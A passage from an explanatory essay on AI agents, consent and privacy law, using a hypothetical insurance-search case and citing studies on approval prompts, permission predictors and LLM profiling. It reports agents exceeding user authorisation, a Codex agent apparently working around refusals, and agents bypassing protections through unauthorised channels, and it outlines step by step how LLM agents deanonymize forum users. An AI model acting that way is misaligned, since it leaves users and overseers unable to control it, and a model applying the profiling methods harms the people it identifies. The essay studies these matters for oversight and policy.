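Software can let routine actions through and ask the user only about risky ones. If a fraction *r* of harmful actions reach her as prompts and she refuses a fraction *c* of those, she stops *r* × *c* of all harmful actions. When the agent asks about everything, *r* is 1, but *c* may fall to about 5%, as it did among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts. If the software picks out 89% of harmful actions, and she sees few enough prompts to keep refusing harmful ones at the early-session rate of 17%, she stops about 15% (0.89 ×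 0.17). That is three times as many, but 85% of harmful actions still go ahead.

Reducing the number of prompts is not enough. Yan gave another group of 44 people only ten prompts, chosen by a model and including all seven cases of overreach. They approved 46% of these, slightly more than the people who answered all 18 prompts. The difference could be chance, and the session was too short to test fatigue, but choosing the right prompts didn't make people answer them better.

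The content of the prompt may matter more. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for a whole task. Many who reject a plan probably want a different approach rather than having spotted a danger, but they must have read the plan to want one. Maya would learn little from a dozen prompts asking to read messages. A single page shown before the form is sent could list each health fact, the insurer that will receive it, and the email it came from. She would then be much more likely to notice her sister's illness on the list. Salerno and colleagues also suggest that prompts should state whether an action can be undone.

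Anthropic mostly took the user out of these decisions. Its automated check blocks a risky action, and the agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. In the test with planted commands, the check stopped 937 of 1,053. The human testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. This is a strong argument for using the automated check on obviously dangerous commands, but a weaker one for using it on personal data, because whether Maya may tell someone about her sister's illness depends on facts about their relationship that aren't in the command.

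The check also makes mistakes about what the user has agreed to. In March, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent did more than the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. It might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history, or approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

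### Why one approval does not cover what follows

Maya told the agent to find cheaper insurance and let it read her inbox. When she approved the search, she did not know what it would find or which insurers the agent would choose. People could still mistake her approval for permission to disclose what the agent found.

The gap grows as the agent divides up the work. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. It notes that one instruction can lead to a long chain of actions that depend on each other. The person supervising may see only the final output, as the AEPD also warned, and the relevant logs may belong to another company.

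Some agents pass parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised to the sub-agent even if the user never asked for it. If Maya's agent told a sub-agent to "complete the family history section", the instruction wouldn't show that Maya had agreed only to a search of her inbox. Anthropic's check therefore runs on the task when the main agent hands it over, and again on the sub-agent's actions before the results come back. One practitioner in the October study said that users can't really perceive what their sub-agents are doing.

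A refusal can be just as narrow. Another practitioner refused several requests from Codex during a debugging session. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner suspected that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily a violation, because developers design agents to try another method when one is blocked. They want users to be able to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If Maya stops her agent from opening the clinic letter, it might find the same diagnosis in her calendar or on a pharmacy receipt, and she would probably consider that a breach of her decision.

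Withdrawing permission later does not undo any of this. If Maya disconnects her inbox, the agent can't read new messages, but her diagnosis may remain in the saved conversation, in a summary that a sub-agent received, and in the insurer's records. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful. Maya can ask the insurer to erase her data, though it may have legal grounds to keep it. If the insurer does erase the data, it must tell anyone it passed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Maya would have to repeat the request for every insurer her agent tried. Her sister could ask for erasure too, but only if she learned of the disclosure.

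## Whether oversight defeats the purpose of an AI agent

Maya gave her agent the insurance search because she did not want to do it herself. If the agent asks her about every message it opens and every box it fills in, she gets back much of the work she was trying to avoid. Opponents of mandatory oversight can build a general argument from cases like hers:

1. People use agents so that they don't have to make decisions.
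2. Oversight hands those decisions back to them.
3. A rule that requires oversight therefore removes the benefit of using an agent.

Wu and colleagues accept much of this objection. An app can't request every permission at installation, because nobody knows yet which data a task will need, and they consider constant interruptions "incompatible with the automation promised by AI agents". But they still call permissions indispensable. They argue that software should handle most of the requests, which would keep a check in place.

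### Which decisions people hand over

The first premise wrongly treats chores and decisions as the same thing. Maya doesn't want to search for insurers or type her address eight times. She may still want to choose the policy and decide which companies learn her diagnosis, because those decisions take a minute and could affect her for years.

Some evidence suggests that people want to keep part of the decision. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants could answer each request for data with "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only once. On average they gave a permanent answer about 45% of the time, and otherwise wanted the assistant to ask again. They were most willing to approve permanently in entertainment (56%) and least willing in finance (22%). The study probably overstates how often people want to be asked,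 because answering a survey takes little effort and the researchers had first prompted participants to think about privacy. Even so, the results suggest that people don't want to give up every decision.

The second premise is true if the agent has to ask before each act, which is how most people picture oversight. But Maya could also set limits before the agent starts, approve only sensitive or irreversible acts, or read a record afterwards. Suppose the agent makes 15 tool calls for each of eight insurers. If Maya had to approve every call, she would get 120 prompts. If she sets limits once and approves only the eight forms that contain health data, she makes nine decisions, and the agent still does all the searching and typing.

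The claim that oversight defeats an agent's purpose is more plausible for some tasks than for others. An agent that answers patients' messages to a doctor overnight makes sensitive disclosures all the time, so requiring a person to approve each one would remove most of the agent's value. Even then, that loss has to be weighed against the harm from a wrong disclosure, so showing that oversight makes an agent less useful doesn't settle whether to require it.

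A better version of the objection is that limits are hardest to write for the open-ended tasks where agents are most useful. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the UK regulator's January 2026 report on agents, notes that it becomes harder to specify fully what a user wants as agents gain autonomy and work in less predictable settings. The objection holds for limits that describe the task, but less so for limits that describe what must not happen. "Don't send anyone's health data without asking me" is as easy to write for an open-ended task like "sort out my finances" as for a narrow one like "renew my policy".

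### How standing limits work

A standing limit, meaning a rule set in advance, needs software outside the model to enforce it, as Summer Yue's deleted inbox showed. For Maya's agent, the limits might look like this:

| Limit | Rule | What the software checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Search only messages from insurers, until Friday | The sender of each message, and the date | An insurer's email may quote a medical report |
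| Purpose | Use what you find only to get quotes | Where the data came from and where it is going | The form may ask for more than a quote requires |
| Recipients | Send forms only to insurers on an approved list | The web address that will receive the form | An approved insurer may pass the data on |
| Spending | Pay up to €50 without asking, and €100 in total | The amount and the running total | A cheap policy may renew at a higher price |
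| Escalation | Stop before sending any health data | The contents of the form | The software may not recognise a health fact |

Access limits are the most reliable safeguard, because an agent can't reveal a letter it has never read. The ICO compares them to "least privilege", the practice of giving each employee or program only the access its work requires. Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, asks whether an agent that helps a company choose suppliers needs a supplier's entire litigation files or only a risk score. Webber also suggests giving agents their own restricted accounts, ending their access when the task is over, and deleting what they collected after a short period, often 30 days. If an outside service only needs to know that a customer has passed an identity check, the company can send it a "yes" instead of the passport scan.

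These measures suit a company's database, where a customer's name and diagnosis are stored in separate fields. They work less well on an inbox, because a rule about senders or folders can only allow or block a whole message. The email from Maya's sister might mention a holiday plan, a recipe and an illness.

The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access to give an agent. Some wanted users to choose the data and tools for each purpose at the start, and perhaps allow more access once the agent had worked well. Others preferred wide access from the start, because an agent with more context performs better and gives more personal results. The cautious approach seems right for personal data, since a user can add access later but can't take back what a company has already read. But Yue's case shows that an agent with a good record can still go wrong.

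Purpose limits are harder to enforce because software can't tell from the data alone whether a use is appropriate. The same policy number is fine in a quote form and wrong in an advertising profile. One solution is to control what passes between parts of the system. AirGapAgent, published by Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues in 2024, splits the job between two models. The first receives the user's data and the task, and selects what the task requires. The second communicates with the outside company but receives only that selection, so a trick question in an insurer's form can't extract anything else. In one test, such a trick cut an ordinary agent's success at protecting user data from 94% to 45%, while the divided agent protected 97%. But the first model can still select information it shouldn't, such as a sister's illness for a family history box, and the second would then pass it to the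 insurer.

In the ICO's example of a spending limit, a person authorises an agent to buy things up to a certain amount, and the agent must ask before spending more. A cap on each purchase is not enough by itself, because under a €50 limit the agent could make ten purchases of €49 without asking. The same problem arises with data. Maya may not mind one insurer having her diagnosis but object to 40 having it, so a limit on recipients should cover how many there are as well as who they are.

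Escalation rules determine when the agent has to stop and ask, and they also have to cover what happens if no answer comes. If the agent goes ahead after an hour of silence, Maya has been notified without getting a chance to decide. The safe default for any irreversible action is therefore to do nothing. Any sub-agent should start with the same limits or tighter ones.

Reviewing a log afterwards takes the least effort but protects people least. Maya can't take back a form, though she can find out that the agent sent it, complain to the insurer and tighten the agent's limits. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the records people need to trace an error can themselves become surveillance. A complete log of Maya's search would contain her clinic letter and her sister's email, perhaps for longer than the task required. They suggest layered logs, in which different people can see different amounts,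 and separate retention periods for routine data and for evidence that a regulator might need. For Maya, one layer might record that the agent sent two health facts to an insurer at 10:14, and a locked layer might hold the facts themselves.

### Letting software answer the requests

Wu and colleagues propose a permission assistant that learns how a user answers requests and then answers for her. To build it, they first collected examples of people's choices. Each participant saw short scenarios about eight areas of life, including health, travel and finance. In five questions, participants picked the tools or data that the assistant would need for a task, and in 20 they decided whether it could share particular data. In five of those 20, the researchers deliberately included data that the task did not require.

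Participants overshared far more often than they undershared. None gave appropriate permissions for every type of data, and only 18.7% did so for at least nine in ten types. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and nearly 38% of the time even when they recognized that it wasn't. They were more careful with details such as passport information and a child's name, which they often withheld even when the task required them.

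The predictor works as follows:

1. It collects a user's earlier decisions, each with the task, the tool and the type of data, and adds her age group, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy.
2. A second program finds people who made similar choices and suggests how she would answer a new request. This is collaborative filtering, the method that shops use to recommend products. The predictor keeps only the suggestions in which this program has high confidence.
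3. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reads all of this as text and answers "allow" or "deny", with a score for how confident it is.

The predictor matched participants' own decisions 85.1% of the time. Participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a program that always answered "allow" would have scored 69%. With no record of a user's earlier decisions, the predictor scored 66.9%, slightly less than that program, although it did refuse some of the requests the user would have refused. With decisions from one to four earlier tasks, it scored 77.7%.

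The predictor refused 14.8% of the requests that users would have allowed, which a user can fix with a click. It also allowed 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused, and these errors are harder to correct because users may never find out which requests were wrongly allowed. If an agent makes ten requests that Maya would refuse, and the errors are independent, there is about an 81% chance that the predictor allows at least one (1 − 0.848¹⁰).

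If the predictor answers only when its confidence is high, its accuracy rises to 94.4%, but it covers just 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would answer about 26, get one or two of them wrong, and leave 74 for the user. That reduces the user's work, but not nearly enough to answer the objection that oversight hands decisions back to the user.

The predictor's accuracy also varied with the type of data and the user. It was perfect on fitness goals and hobbies, about which people largely agree, but scored only 59.1% on payment details and 63.6% on employment details. It was most likely to approve a request wrongly in the social domain (23.3%), where data about other people probably comes up most. It was much more accurate for users with consistent habits. For one participant, who was relaxed about travel and health but guarded about shopping and money, it was right 49% of the time,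 about the same as chance.

These figures come from the easier cases, because the researchers trained and tested the predictor only on permanent answers. They left out the "ask me next time" answers, which made up more than half of the total and presumably covered the requests on which people had not made up their minds. Even a perfect predictor would reproduce the user's mistakes, including her tendency to share data that the task doesn't need. Wu and colleagues present the predictor as a proof of concept, and expect a full system to let users decide uncertain cases, correct mistakes and withdraw permissions. Within fixed limits on recipients and health data, the predictor could reasonably take over low-risk requests, such as those for music preferences.

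### Whether an agent can judge what is proper to share

An agent might do better to ask whether a disclosure is proper than to guess what Maya would click. It would need a standard for that, and many researchers use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Judging a flow requires knowing who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

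Maya's sister emailed her own health information to a relative in confidence. When the agent copies it into the form, the subject and the fact stay the same, but the sender is now software, the recipient is a company that sets prices, and the information is no longer shared in confidence. On this view, the disclosure can be wrong even though Maya was entitled to read the email. The theory also explains why a simple list of "private" data fails, since Maya's diagnosis belongs in a message to her doctor but not in one to her landlord.

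Norms about sharing personal information can be unclear. People routinely tell doctors about their relatives' illnesses, and few relatives would mind. Some people also answer insurers' questions about family history, and it is harder to say whether relatives accept that or just never hear about it. A norm can also be bad, since a practice may be customary only because one side has had no power to object. An agent that has learned from ordinary human behaviour will learn such customs too.

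AgentDAM, a benchmark that Arman Zharmagambetov and colleagues published in 2025, tests this kind of judgement. It gives an agent tasks on simulated websites along with personal information, some of it irrelevant, and measures whether the agent uses sensitive information only when the task requires it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all sometimes used sensitive details they did not need, though instructions about privacy reduced these leaks. The test also gave a more realistic picture than asking models questions about privacy, which suggests that a model can describe the right behaviour and then fail to follow it during a task.

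CIMemories, by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, also from 2025, tests assistants that remember facts about a user from one task to the next. Each invented user has more than 100 stored facts, and the task determines which ones are proper to mention. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the facts it should have withheld. The violation rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. Telling models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem, since they tended to share everything or nothing.

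Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents leak data at the end of 2026. The way leaks accumulate is likely to matter for longer, because a personal agent may do hundreds of tasks a year with the same memory. A failure rate that looks negligible in one task can expose a good part of someone's life within a year.

Newer agents have given regulators other reasons not to rely on a model's own judgement. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. The regulator said that in some reported cases agents had bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels. These cases are a reason to put limits where the model can't get around them, though an agent that respects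 every limit can still misjudge what to tell an insurer.

### Who has to set the limits

Maya would need some skill to write the limits in the table above. In its January report, the ICO doubts that ordinary users know enough to apply and update such controls without help, or to deal with problems when an agent works too fast or in too complex a way for them to follow. It says suppliers are responsible for having good controls in place before they sell an agent and for making sure that it suits the customer's tasks. The ICO adds that an organisation may not fully control what its agent does, but still controls whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

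This division of work is sensible because a supplier can build one good set of defaults for millions of users, most of whom will never change them. But it depends on the supplier's incentives. A supplier that wants its assistant to seem helpful has a reason to choose permissive defaults. The ICO warns that personal assistants could concentrate a lot of information about a person in one product.

The report has little legal force because the ICO expressly says that it is not guidance, as Inside Privacy notes. In May the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents during 2026/27, and in October it asked for evidence on six themes, including transparency and accountability. The answers will also inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the regulator will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).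 The ICO's questions are quite practical. The eight on transparency cover summaries after each task and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The ICO concedes that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges".

The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, repeats the regulator's earlier position that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent do the work. An insurer or an employer can relieve its staff of making decisions, but it remains responsible for them, so it can't defend itself by arguing that oversight defeats the purpose of using an agent.

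In the same month as the ICO's report, Singapore's government published a framework for organisations that deploy agents. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), sets out its four parts. Organisations should first choose suitable uses and limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should then define "significant checkpoints" that require human approval, add technical controls such as testing and lists of permitted services, and inform and train users. This is close to the combination of standing limits and selective approval that would leave Maya with nine decisions instead of 120. The ministry gives automation bias as one reason for care.

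The framework is guidance, and its value depends on whether organisations can tell if their limits work. In October, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reported on a starter kit that checks which tools an agent used, which data it accessed and what it decided. A company could use the kit to find out whether its agent opens files the task doesn't require, which a user would struggle to discover alone.

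In November, Singapore's authorities advised people who use AI agents at home that "you cannot treat them like human assistants" and give them the same broad access and trust, according to CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* (2026). The advice weakens a common argument for delegating freely, that people have always handed their diaries and letters to secretaries. But it again makes users responsible for limiting that access and trust, which the ICO doubts they can do.

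### What Maya cannot decide for her sister

Standing limits, prompts and predictors all serve Maya's wishes. She can risk an insurer learning her own diagnosis in return for an easier afternoon, but she isn't entitled to accept the risk to her sister, who gets nothing in return. The first premise of the objection fails here for a different reason: an agent can spare Maya only the decisions that were hers to make.

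The predictor might learn that Maya, and people like her, usually let an agent answer family history questions. That data comes only from people who fill in forms, not from the relatives they describe. The ICO notes that a personal assistant may need information about third parties the user deals with, but in all its examples of control, the person or organisation that deploys the agent makes the choice.

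Defenders of agents fairly point out that nobody could use one that needed consent from everyone whose messages it searched, since an ordinary inbox holds messages from hundreds of people. A rule can treat searching and disclosing differently. When the agent searches the inbox, the developer's servers receive the sister's email, which is a real loss of privacy for her, but when it fills in the form, a company that sets prices by health learns about her illness. A default that stops an agent from sending sensitive facts about other people to a new recipient would still allow the search and would interrupt few tasks.

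The agent would still have to deal with the empty box. It could ask Maya, who could then call her sister. It could leave the box blank and tell Maya so, but the insurer may later refuse to pay a claim if she held back the answer. It could also give a less specific answer, such as "a close relative has had a heart condition", although this hides little if Maya has only one sister and both her parents are healthy.

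The insurer can deal with this better than either sister because it writes the form. It could ask only about conditions that affect the price, with a yes or no for close relatives as a group, and refuse free text, where an agent might paste part of an email. That would protect every applicant's relatives, even if the applicant's agent has no limits.

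## What AI can infer about people, and how the law treats it

An insurer that stops asking about family history may still learn about it, because its model can infer facts that applicants never gave it. Organisations get personal data in three ways. People knowingly provide some of it, as Maya does when she gives her date of birth. Organisations observe some of it, such as which pages she reads and how long she hesitates over a question about smoking. They infer the rest from data they already hold. The insurer's conclusion that Maya has a further health risk is an inference, and so is a credit score.

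Maya knows what she provided and can probably guess what a website observes, but she can't list what a company has inferred. Agents also blur the distinction between provided, observed and inferred data. Maya's diagnosis looks to the insurer like something she provided, although her agent chose to send it. If the agent had inferred the diagnosis from a pharmacy receipt, the insurer would have received a guess presented as fact. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the ICO lists unintended inference of sensitive data as one of the risks of agents.

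### From a remark to a personal fact

Suppose an anonymous commenter complains about waiting for a hook turn on the way to work, grumbles that a shop now charges more for "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, repeat this example from earlier research. A model can reason roughly as follows:

1. In a hook turn, a driver turns right from the left-hand lane. Drivers make this turn mostly in Melbourne, so the commenter probably lives there.
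2. 34D is a bra size, so the commenter is probably a woman.
3. *Twin Peaks* first aired in 1990 and 1991. Someone who was at secondary school then would have been roughly 45 to 50 in 2023.

Each step could be wrong. The commenter might be shopping for someone else, or might have seen a repeat years later. If each of the three conclusions independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 73% (0.9³).

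Melbourne has about five million people, perhaps 200,000 of them women of that age, so the commenter is still anonymous. But each new clue shrinks the group, and an agent can look for clues in several places. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a student posts a screenshot of an email accepting a first paper at a conference, with the name hidden. A second post mentions food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The city has only one university, and the conference lists its accepted papers with authors' names and affiliations, so the agent can find the student's name.

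The model needs no special training for this. Its training text already covered traffic rules, clothing sizes and television, so an ordinary instruction to describe the author is enough.

### What researchers have measured

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of what AI can infer about people from their online posts. The researchers read 520 Reddit profiles and labelled them for eight attributes, then compared nine models' guesses with those labels. The best model, GPT-4, matched the labels on its first guess about 85% of the time, with 98% for sex, 86% for location and 63% for income. It cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time. The test showed that a model could replace a human investigator, but it did not measure how often either was right about the person.

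Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed places, names, dates and ages. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, because the tool left clues such as local slang. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) argues that redaction and similar protections cannot fully address inference.

These models are now obsolete, but later researchers have tested inference on more realistic material. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users directly stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then asked Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They compared its answers with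 what the users had reported about themselves. On a weighted F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications and is 1 for a perfect result, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Most of the evidence for country and gender was in the first 5% of a user's history.

For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while chats revealed more about age, education and voting preference. A company that holds both could therefore learn more than it would from either alone.

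Chen and colleagues gave an AI agent the names and employers of 30 consenting computer scientists and had it build a profile of each from public sources. People then checked every fact in the profiles.

| Who built the profile | Facts per person | Correct | False facts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | About 7 | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | About 5 | 5 minutes |
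| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | About 21 | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 0 | 18 minutes |

Each profile cost less than $3, so automation could make it affordable to profile a whole town, which would be too expensive with human experts. The experts in the table made no mistakes, but they found far less than the agent in a similar time. The agent would probably find less about most people than it did about academics, who publish an unusual amount about themselves under their own names.

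The opposite task is finding the name behind an anonymous account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, an agent with web search named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

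To work at a larger scale, they built a four-step process. A model summarises what each account reveals, software finds the most similar profiles, a stronger model picks the best match, and a confidence score determines whether to name anyone. They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of named matches were right, the process found 45% of the accounts. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

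People who link their accounts publicly are not trying to hide, so the share found would probably be lower among people who are trying to stay anonymous. Everyone in the main tests also had a match to find. If many people in a search had no match, more of the named matches would be wrong. But Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists, it appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though nobody could fully verify the matches.

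In a test on Reddit film forums, the process identified 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A pseudonym may therefore still protect an occasional commenter fairly well, but it protects someone who has posted for years much less.

### When the inference is wrong

Inference errors affect some groups more than others. Zaman and Garimella found that the model classified half of the women as men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country (often the US or Britain), and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Its written reasons relied on stereotypes, such as that technical questions come from men and fluent English from Americans. A Pakistani woman who writes software might therefore keep her privacy but see job advertisements meant for someone else. The company using the model would not see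 this problem from an overall accuracy figure.

When a trait is rare, a model that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose one applicant in 100 has a certain illness, and a model is right about 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. Among 10,000 applicants, it correctly flags 90 people and wrongly flags 990. An insurer could truthfully call the model 90% accurate, even though eleven of every twelve people it flags don't have the illness.

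Assistants also fill in gaps about their own users. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set personal tasks, such as choosing a gift or describing the person's flat. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person lacked adequate support in the three facts. The share was 27% for the most concrete tasks and 59% for the most imaginative. An unsupported guess can be true, so these figures don't measure errors, and describing a flat from three facts requires some invention.

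An invented detail in a gift suggestion does little damage, but an assistant with a memory might save it and later treat it as fact. In a small follow-up by Sun and colleagues, nine of the 12 models steadily added inferred details over eight rounds of conversation, and those that added the most rarely removed any. The researchers had told the models to preserve earlier details and used only two invented people, so the result is suggestive at best. If it holds for real assistants, Maya's agent might present a guess about her to an insurer as fact.

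The harm depends on who acts on the inference. Maya pays more if the insurer wrongly assumes she shares her adopted sister's inherited risk. If an agent wrongly attributes an anonymous post to someone, that person could lose their job. Correct inferences can also do harm, for example by revealing a pregnancy to an employer, so improving accuracy solves only part of the problem.

### Whether an inference is personal data

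Maya has data protection rights over the insurer's conclusion only if it counts as her personal data. The test in EU law is whether the information relates to her, and two judgments differ on how this test applies to someone else's assessment of a person.

In the 2014 *YS* case, applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal document in which an official had analysed their cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that facts in the document, such as an applicant's name and religion, were personal data, but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the analysis was at most information about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant. Data protection law gives people access to their data so that they can check and correct it, but an applicant could not check a legal analysis for accuracy in that way.

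Three years later, in the case of a trainee accountant who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script, the court ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-434/16 Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) explains that personal data includes opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The court also held that whether information is personal data does not depend on whether rights of access and correction would follow, which is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *YS*.

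One way to reconcile the cases is to separate conclusions about a person from reasoning about rules. "Maya has a raised risk of heart disease" is about Maya, and the insurer uses it to set her price, so it is her personal data under *Nowak*. "Our tariff adds 20% for this risk" is about the insurer's rules, and under *YS* the analysis behind it may not be personal data that she has a right to see. A model's inference will usually be more like the examiner's comment in *Nowak* than the official's legal analysis in *YS*.

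Even so, the right to correct an inference may achieve little. An exam candidate can't use it to correct his wrong answers, but he can use it if someone mixed up his script with another candidate's. Maya could object if the insurer had used another customer's file or had treated her sister as a blood relative. A prediction based on correct facts is harder to challenge. If the model gives her a 20% chance of illness and she stays healthy, that doesn't show the figure was wrong.

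### Sensitive traits that data reveals indirectly

The GDPR forbids processing special categories of data, such as data about health, sexual orientation or political opinions, unless an exception applies. If the ban covered only data that states these facts explicitly, a company could avoid it by inferring them from ordinary data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of this gap in August 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, including information about their partners, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers may be able to deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. The court held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly" a person's sexual orientation counts as processing special category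 data. The judges feared that a narrower reading would undermine the stronger protection meant for such data.

Later rulings went further. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to find it out. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies is health data, even if the medicines don't require a prescription and the customer may be buying for someone else. The prohibition therefore still applies to a pharmacy that infers a pregnancy from purchases, even if its software is sometimes wrong.

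The court has not settled how likely a deduction must be for the underlying data to count as special category data. A partner's name is usually a much stronger clue to a sensitive trait than a taste in films, but a capable model may find some evidence of such a trait in almost any long text. A literal reading of the judgments could therefore make most chat histories and inboxes special category data. Judges will probably resist that result, but they have not explained what limit they would apply.

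Legislators may also change the rule. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would let sensitive data remain in AI systems if removing it took disproportionate effort. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* argues that this would weaken protection for both inferred and explicit data, especially alongside a proposed permission to process sensitive data to detect bias. Developers could then collect or infer a trait to test for fairness and later claim they couldn't remove it. That risk is real, but Zaman and Garimella needed to know who the women were to find that their model misclassified half of them. A permission limited to testing, with a duty to delete the data afterwards, would address much of EDRi's concern.

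### American state laws

California's consumer privacy act explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities. In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion that a business must disclose these inferences to a consumer who asks what it knows about her. The opinion applies whether the business generated the inference or bought it, and even if it drew the inference from public records. Courts give such opinions weight but do not have to follow them.

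The opinion doesn't give consumers a way to remove an inference. California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, but a business creates inferences itself. Maya could therefore learn that a shop had labelled her as pregnant and ask it to correct the label if it was wrong, but she might not be able to make the shop delete an accurate label.

| Kind of data | EU: right to see it | EU: right to take it to another company | California: right to see it | California: right to deletion |
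|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provided | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Observed | Yes | Yes, according to regulators | Yes | Yes |
| Inferred | Usually, after *Nowak* | No, according to regulators | Yes, if the business uses it for a profile | Probably not |

All of these rights have exceptions, but people generally have the weakest rights over the data they are least likely to know about.

Other states have since written inference into their laws. Colorado's 2023 privacy rules generally require consent for "sensitive data inferences", which are conclusions about matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Washington's My Health My Data Act, also from 2023, protects health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that scores shoppers on how likely they are to be pregnant. Connecticut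 amended its privacy law in 2025 so that, from July 2026, the right of access expressly includes inferences.

In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission used its general power against unfair business practices to accuse the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling sensitive characteristics, such as religious and political views, that the company had inferred from people's movements. The company settled, so no court ruled on whether selling such inferences was unfair.

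### A right to reasonable inferences

Access helps Maya only after the insurer has drawn its conclusion, and only if she asks. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European law protects people too weakly against inferences, even when it treats those inferences as personal data. Its rules mostly govern the data that goes into a system and give people little control over how organisations evaluate them. They proposed a new right to cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation, and hard-to-verify predictions or opinions that organisations use for important decisions.

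Before drawing such an inference, the organisation would have to justify three things:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

Afterwards, the affected person could challenge an inference as unreasonable. In Maya's case, the insurer would first have to justify basing a price on a relative's illness, taken from a private email. It would then have to show that the illness predicts claims, and that the model can distinguish an inherited risk from an illness in the family. It would probably fail the last test, because the model did not account for whether the sisters were biologically related. Maya could raise the adoption, but a proper justification beforehand would have protected every applicant with an adopted relative.

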